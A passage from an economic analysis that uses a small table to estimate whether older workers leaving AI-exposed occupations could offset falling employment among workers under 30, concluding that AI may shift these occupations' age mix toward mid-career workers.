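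The fall in young employment linked to AI is much smaller than in this example, so a smaller rise in exits could offset it. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 3 to 8 percent over three years for each standard deviation of exposure. Suppose that employment at ages 30 to 54 doesn't change, that a quarter of workers are under 30, as in the occupations Dominski and colleagues studied, and that 23 percent are 55 or over, as in the US workforce.

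| Fall in workers under 30 over three years | Fall in all workers under 55 | Rise in yearly exit rate at 55 and over needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.5 points |
| 8% | 2.6% | 0.9 points |

Sanzenbacher's estimate of 0.50 points would more than offset the smallest fall in young employment, roughly balance the middle one and offset just over half of the largest. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure exposure differently and some people return to work after stopping. An extra 0.5 points a year for three years would leave only about 1.5 percent fewer older workers, which is consistent with the small, uncertain changes in employment after 50 in the survey and payroll data.

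AI could therefore change an exposed occupation's age mix without much changing its share of older workers. If fewer young people join and more older people leave, a larger share of the remaining workers will be in mid-career.
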